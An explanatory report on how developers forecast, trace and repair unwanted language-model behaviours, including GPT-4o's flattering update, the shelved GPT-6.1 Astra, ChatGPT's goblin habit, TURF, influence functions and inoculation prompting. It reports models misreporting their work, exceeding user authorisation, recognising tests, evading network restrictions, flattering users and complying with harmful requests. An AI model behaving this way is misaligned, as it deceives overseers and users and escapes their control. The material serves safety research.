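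Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the team hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

An outsider can therefore estimate roughly which failures are common and which are rare. This estimate is useful when no other independent one exists, but it is too imprecise to check a developer's claim that a rate has fallen by a third. WildChat also consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may represent users of other companies' models less well, and it can't represent long tasks with tools.

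### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Evaluators could detect rarer failures with the same number of conversations by sampling risky ones more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards, a method Williams and colleagues leave to future work. If 1% of conversations concern medicines, finding no failures in 100,000 of them would show that dangerous answers about medicines occur in fewer than 0.00003% of all conversations, but the other 99% would remain untested.

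In February 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This takes many samples per query, because a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities.

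Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of n queries will have. The team wanted Q for a very large n from a small sample. They gave each query a score that rises with its elicitation probability p:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. Since one query in n exceeds Q(n), this means

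log(1/n) = b − sψ,

where b and s are constants. Solving for ψ and undoing the definition of the score gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−1/s), with C = e^(−b/s).

The team estimated b and s from the ten highest scores in the sample and extended the line to larger n.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000. If the power law holds, the exponent halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Although none of the 1,000 test queries was likely to produce a harmful answer, a set of 100,000 should include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten.

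Small probabilities also accumulate over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

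In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute but only approximates the chance of useful help. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports an average error of 0.05 for the highest probability, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

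The forecasts assume that queries after release will come from the same source as the sample. In the misuse tests, this assumption held by design because one model had written all the queries for a substance from a single instruction. Real attackers change their approach when one fails and share what works, and the power law doesn't cover kinds of query missing from the sample. The method also depends heavily on ten queries, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. It is best suited to a known danger where even one success would be serious and the developer has a realistic collection of attempts.

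### The flattering GPT-4o

These methods estimate how often a pattern will appear, but developers have to decide what rate is acceptable. They must weigh the harm of each case and the number of users against the improvements in the new model. OpenAI made opposite decisions in two well-documented cases.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released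 the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model will often do better when users compare it with its predecessor. User approval was therefore not evidence against the testers' concern. Given the testers' unease, OpenAI should have delayed the release until it had measured what they had noticed. Deployment simulation might have helped, but only if someone had written a grader for flattery or the automated audit had detected it. None of the 20 categories in the 2026 study covers flattery in general.

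### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better at completing complex tasks, but it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points.

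The two faults came partly from an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen the improvement and missed both faults.

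In 2026 OpenAI had measurements of the behaviour that worried it, while in 2025 it had only an impression. The measurements probably made it easier to stop the release, but the circumstances also differed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and a few days before the decision OpenAI had paused some training after another agent got around its network restrictions. Releasing a model that also exceeded its limits would have been damaging.

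Outsiders can't judge how strict the release decision was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not name the evaluations. The press accounts give no rates or threshold.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. The company had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's last released version. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed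 more signs of recognising tests.

The first regression resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to a level it considered acceptable, or applied a different standard. Readers can't tell which without comparable figures for all three models. The second regression makes the similar scores less reassuring.

### What a release report should state

These cases suggest what a reader needs in order to judge a release. For each pattern, a report should describe what the developers looked for and how, which conversations they used, how many cases their method would have missed, what they predicted, and how they will check. Here is an invented entry for a model that makes up web links:

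| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Pattern sought | Answers with links to pages that never existed; suspected after an inspection of the preference data |
| Method | Deployment simulation; a grader flags suspicious links and a person checks each one |
| Sample | 200,000 conversations drawn at random from September; no business customers or attached files |
| Detection rate | The grader caught 80 of 100 known cases hidden in the sample |
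| Result | 50 flags, of which 40 were correct |
| Frozen prediction | 25 cases per 100,000 conversations, recorded before release |
| Limit set in advance | No release above 50 per 100,000 |
| Check after release | Same grader, 200,000 new conversations, in the second and third weeks |

The prediction is calculated from the rows above it. If the grader catches 80% of cases, 40 confirmed cases suggest that the sample contained 40 / 0.8 = 50, not counting the 100 that the developers had hidden in it. That is a rate of 25 per 100,000, and chance variation in the count of 40 gives a range of roughly 17 to 33.

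The detection rate is the figure most often missing from reports. Without it, "no cases found" could mean that the model is sound or that the grader missed cases. Developers can estimate the rate for a known pattern by hiding known cases, as in the example, and for unknown patterns by running audits with planted behaviours. The report should also list patterns that the developers suspected but did not test, since readers will otherwise assume that any pattern it leaves out is not a problem.

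Recording predictions in advance matters because analysts can improve a forecast without meaning to. Williams and colleagues published every version of their forecasts. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026 and revised it on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the outcomes. In the comparison with challenging prompts, p was 0.13 for the original forecasts and 0.006 for the revised ones. The revised forecasts' p-value rose to 0.047 after the team corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates. OpenAI had only the first set when it released the model, and that set did not clearly beat the usual tests.

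Checks after release need to continue for longer than a few weeks. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions between measurements. Developers should therefore repeat the measurement after each such change and publish the result beside the original prediction. OpenAI took a step towards regular disclosure in September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

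## Tracing a pattern to its cause and repairing it

Once developers know about an unwanted pattern, they can suppress it with an instruction or look for what caused the model to learn it. An instruction is quick, but it leaves the pattern in the model, and the same cause can produce it again in the next model.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for the cause of a learned pattern. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

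The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

times as frequent there as in the other settings. A fashion for the word on the internet would have spread more evenly.

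The playful instructions explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI took responses from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the reward were unrelated to the words, that figure should be about 50%.

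OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Fine-tuning could then spread the pattern further, because developers reuse a model's responses as training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

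In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI's lead researcher asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, it drew something closer to a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported this instruction the day before OpenAI explained it, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

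The evidence that the reward caused the pattern is strong but incomplete. OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the reward. Responses with goblins were also probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the word itself. OpenAI could test this by replacing the goblin with another playful image and scoring the response again. The result matters for the repair, because a new reward for playfulness could lead the model to overuse another word.

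### TURF

Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to trace a language model's faults to its fine-tuning data. TURF starts from one faulty answer and looks for the prompt feature that triggered it.

TURF first prepares the dataset. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every answer, such as "provides code examples". Another model converts each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, which puts "informal tone" and "casual register" together. To trace a faulty answer, it takes these steps:

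1. Have a language model describe the answer in ten phrases, without seeing the standard that the answer violated. A model that sees the standard tends to write only that the answer "didn't follow instructions".
2. Have a second model, which does see the standard, pick the three phrases most responsible for the fault.
3. For each of these phrases, find the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data.
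4. Count how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs with those answers.
5. Among the features of the faulty prompt, report the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

Murray and colleagues used TURF to find out why Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had requested. Highly formal vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those cases come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also claimed that Ai2, the institute that made it, had created other companies' models. The cause was 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, out of about 940,000 training examples.

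The team also linked Tülu 3's habit of inventing results from an algebra library to the mathematics dataset with many LaTeX prompts. The habit persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which surprised the team because that training rewarded correct answers and the invented results were often wrong.

Simpler searches are sometimes enough. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details of that phone.

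A high count in TURF can be misleading when the feature is common throughout the dataset. If 80% of all prompts were formal, a count of 831 out of 1,000 would be close to the expected 800. If only 5% were formal, 831 would be about 17 times the expected count. Auditors should therefore compare each count with the feature's share of the whole dataset.

A search of the data can also miss the original cause. In the goblin case, it would have led to GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, but the habit in those examples probably came from earlier models that the Nerdy reward had shaped.

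### Influence functions

TURF is one form of data attribution, the search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Influence functions, an older form, estimate how the model would have turned out without a given example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining the model once for every example would measure this directly but takes too much computing. Influence functions instead calculate the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight in training.

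Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. If z gets a small extra weight ε, the slope of the total loss must be zero at the new minimum:

∇(average loss) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Now let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by the slope of f gives

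influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so f should change by about −1/n times the influence.

Suppose a model's only parameter, θ, is its prediction for every case. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 4. Here H is 1 and the slope of the loss for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence of that value on θ is 6. The formula predicts that removing it will lower θ by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The formula predicts the right direction but too small a drop, because it is accurate only for small changes to the training data and this one removes a quarter of the examples. With thousands of examples, the error would be negligible.

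Language models violate the assumptions more seriously. Their training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual workarounds, which include approximating H, compressing the gradients (the slopes of the loss), and tracking the parameters through training.

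Researchers test the approximations by retraining models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 training runs of GPT-2, a small language model, each on a random half of the data. It adds up the estimated influences of the examples in each half and checks whether the totals rank the models in the same order as their actual losses.

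Influence estimates have had mixed results in tracing a pattern to the training examples that caused it. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada". Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact and retraining led the model to repeat fewer of the false facts than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting data. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that a high score may reflect another feature the example shares with the test prompt. Someone tracing a wrong date of birth might get examples that mention the same person but no date.

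### Attribution with a probe

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compares hidden states instead of gradients. The paper studies OLMo 2, an open model that refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version complied 7.6% of the time. The fault arose unintentionally from preference training on 378,341 pairs. In some of these pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

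Let a(p, r) be the average hidden state over response r to prompt p, measured in the model as it was before preference training. If training changed the model's answer to a prompt from r₀ to r₁, the change in behaviour is

v = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀),

and the direction in which a preference pair pushes the model is

d = a(p, chosen) − a(p, rejected).

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between v and d, v·d / (‖v‖‖d‖). It is 1 if the pair pushes exactly towards the new behaviour and negative if it pushes away. Xiao and Aranguri averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the fault and used the result, which they call a probing vector, to rank all the pairs. Adding a multiple of this vector to the earlier model's activity raised compliance on such prompts from 0% to 29%, with little effect on harmful requests that lacked the extra instruction. The vector therefore captured this fault rather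 than harmfulness in general.

They compared the probe with LESS, a cheaper relative of influence functions that measures how similar two gradients are, and with a language model that rated how toxic each response was. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. The table shows how often the new models complied:

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
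|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| LESS | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Toxicity ratings | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random choice | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

The probe took the least compute. It did best when the team removed many pairs, but the other two methods were better at finding the 3,000 worst pairs. Small differences in the table mean little, since random removal alone gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%.

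The $30 also does not include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. The team generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from two models, each with and without the extra instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers. The comparison with LESS is fair because LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity ratings did not need them.

The methods also require different kinds of access. The probe requires the model from before preference training, the preference pairs and a good set of examples of the fault. It took 12 hours of processor time instead of 128 because it doesn't use gradients. Influence functions require gradients for every training example, but they also work for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where there are no pairs to compare. Xiao and Aranguri tested their method thoroughly on only one fault in one family of models.

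### Why the test of a cause is retraining

A training example ranks high because it resembles the behaviour or because a formula connects the two. The model might have behaved the same way without that example, for instance because it had already learned the pattern in pretraining. Switching off a concept inside the model can show what produces an answer, but not which data taught the model to use the concept that way. To find out which data caused the behaviour, developers have to change the suspected data, keep everything else the same, retrain from the same starting point and see whether the behaviour changes. Murray and colleagues did this when they varied the examples behind Tülu 3's denial of true inventions.

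Such an experiment needs a control. Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30,000 pairs. Compliance fell to 1.7% when they swapped the pairs that the probe ranked highest, but it also fell to 5.0% when they swapped random pairs, so part of the effect did not depend on which pairs they chose. Training several copies with different random seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

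If the behaviour persists after retraining without the suspected data, that data may still be a cause. Two datasets can each be enough to teach the same pattern, so removing only one changes nothing. Developers can test for this by removing both. They can also remove whole sources to save computing. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four source models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, compliance fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method.

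### Changing the data, the reward or the model's activity

If a pattern comes from identifiable examples, developers can remove those examples or only the words that carry the pattern. If it comes from a separate part of the reward, they can remove that part, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward. They then lose whatever the reward was meant to achieve, but this mattered little to OpenAI because it had also retired the Nerdy personality.

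Often the unwanted part is mixed into a single score. Developers can then subtract an estimate of it:

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, links added log 3 to the reward, and with β = 1 the share of responses with links rose from 50% to 75%. Let s be log 3 for a response with links and 0 for one without. With λ = 1, the share stays at 50%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 63%, and with λ = 2 it falls to 25%, so too strong a correction teaches the model to avoid links. Accuracy is unaffected here because s responds only to links. A real detector often responds to related features too, and the correction then changes those as well.

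Developers can steer a model by adding a concept's direction to its activity during training, then leaving it out when people use the model. If the addition already makes the model likely to produce the unwanted concept, training pushes the parameters less strongly towards producing it. Bhalla and colleagues found that the results depended on which responses they steered. To protect refusals of harmful requests, they first steered towards refusal while the model was learning from the chosen responses, many of which complied. The training seemed to work against the addition, and steering towards refusal became less effective in the finished model. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better because the addition accounted for the refusals there, so training pushed the model less strongly away from refusing.

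### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea by asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompt. Developers then use the model without that request. Two teams proposed the method in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour. Similarly, telling the model during this training that it was malicious and evil removed most of the misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

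The team's explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. In a simple model of one yes-or-no choice, let the probability of the trait be p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A training example that shows the trait then pushes a upwards in proportion to

d(log p)/da = 1 − p.

If the model uses Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original size.

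Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on a spurious correlation. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. The training prompt told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience. The best prompt of this kind recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, as measured on test reviews where the correlation was reversed. Prompts about food or shoe size did much worse, so developers have to know the pattern before they can inoculate against it.

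Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the trait in the untrained model. In four settings, the correlation between this strength and the prompt's success was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat on programming tasks, but they still reduced the cheating it learned. The explanation based on surprise does not cover this result. One prompt, which told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out harmful traits at all, possibly because the model refuses, and that asking it to play a villain works better.

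Dubiński and colleagues later found a more serious weakness. They showed that an inoculated model can behave well on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training context, and that such triggers are hard to list in advance. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), models inoculated with an ordinary English label gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when a user typed the label. Replacing the label with a specially trained new word cut this to at most 8%, but one of the three models lost part of a trait the researchers wanted to keep, and the method failed on two other tasks. Even a secret word leaves some risk, since a model trained with such a word was sensitive to prompts about related ideas, such as being in "quarantine mode" (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026).

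*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the inoculation prompt off some clean examples, so that the model also trains on normal behaviour under normal instructions. Varying those instructions reduced the unwanted trait further on average.

### The repairs side by side

Bhalla and colleagues compared removing data, correcting the reward, steering and inoculation prompting in the same training process. They first planted five traits, including a fondness for goblins, by changing the data for 5% of the prompts. Then they turned to patterns that were already in the Dolci preference data:

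| Pattern | Result of the repairs |
|---|---|
| Five planted traits | All four methods reduced them; removing single words or tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence |
| Too much formatting | Removing tokens and correcting the reward worked best |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Correcting the reward was the most consistent across four models; inoculation gave no consistent improvement |
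| Invented links | The best method reduced them, but not to the level before preference training |
| Flattery about physics | The best method lowered the average, but the change could be due to chance |

The formatting experiments show why a precise repair is difficult. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually made others rarer too, including tables and emojis. Detectors built from a sparse autoencoder caused fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting, probably because the autoencoder splits bold text into several narrower concepts.

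Flattery about physics was even harder to correct. The preference data contained little flattery on other subjects, so there were few examples from which to learn a separate concept of flattery. The model had also scored high on general tests of flattery before preference training. A stronger correction only returned it to about that level, and a very strong one reduced its general ability. The odd fan fiction in Dolci posed a similar problem. Bhalla and colleagues filtered it out of the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found many more examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage.

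Correcting the reward is a good first choice for preference training if a reliable detector exists, because developers can adjust the strength of the correction. Removing data is simpler when the pattern is confined to a few clear examples. Inoculation prompting suits supervised fine-tuning when the trait appears throughout data that developers can't replace, but it requires the most careful testing afterwards.

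### Checking a repair

Developers should test the repaired model on wordings they did not use for the repair. For OLMo 2's fault, that means new harmless instructions as well as new harmful requests. After inoculation, the tests should include the training prompt itself, paraphrases of it and any unusual format in the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most effective at bringing a trait back put the model into an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. Developers could use this similarity, which is a better guide than similar wording, to choose test prompts, though the study covers only two traits in one family of models.

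If a stopgap instruction is in place, developers also need to run the test without it. With the instruction, a low count of goblins in Codex is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 no longer tends to mention them. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so people outside the company can make this comparison too.

Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another, so the next step is to check for a substitute pattern. Someone who counted only goblins after the repair could miss an increase in raccoons, or in a new image that isn't a creature. Comparing the old and new models' answers to the same prompts, concept by concept or by reading a sample, can reveal changes that nobody thought to count.

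Finally, developers should measure what the model has lost. Xiao and Aranguri used a test of school mathematics and a test of needless refusals:

| Change to 30,000 preference pairs | Mathematics score | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| Removed, chosen by the probe | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| Removed at random | 72.0% | 8.8% |
| Responses swapped, chosen by the probe | 68.2% | 11.2% |
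| Responses swapped at random | 68.5% | 10.8% |

Swapping the pairs lowered mathematics scores by about four points no matter how the pairs were chosen, so the loss came from reversing so many preferences, not from the probe's selection. Removing the pairs did not lower them. Needless refusals rose after removal, by an amount small enough to be chance, but a repair that makes a model refuse more would be expected to have this side effect. A larger test could show whether the rise is real.

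A repair also has to cover any data that the faulty model wrote. Its responses may already be in the fine-tuning set for the next model, as the goblins were in GPT-5.5's, so developers need to search that set before training begins.
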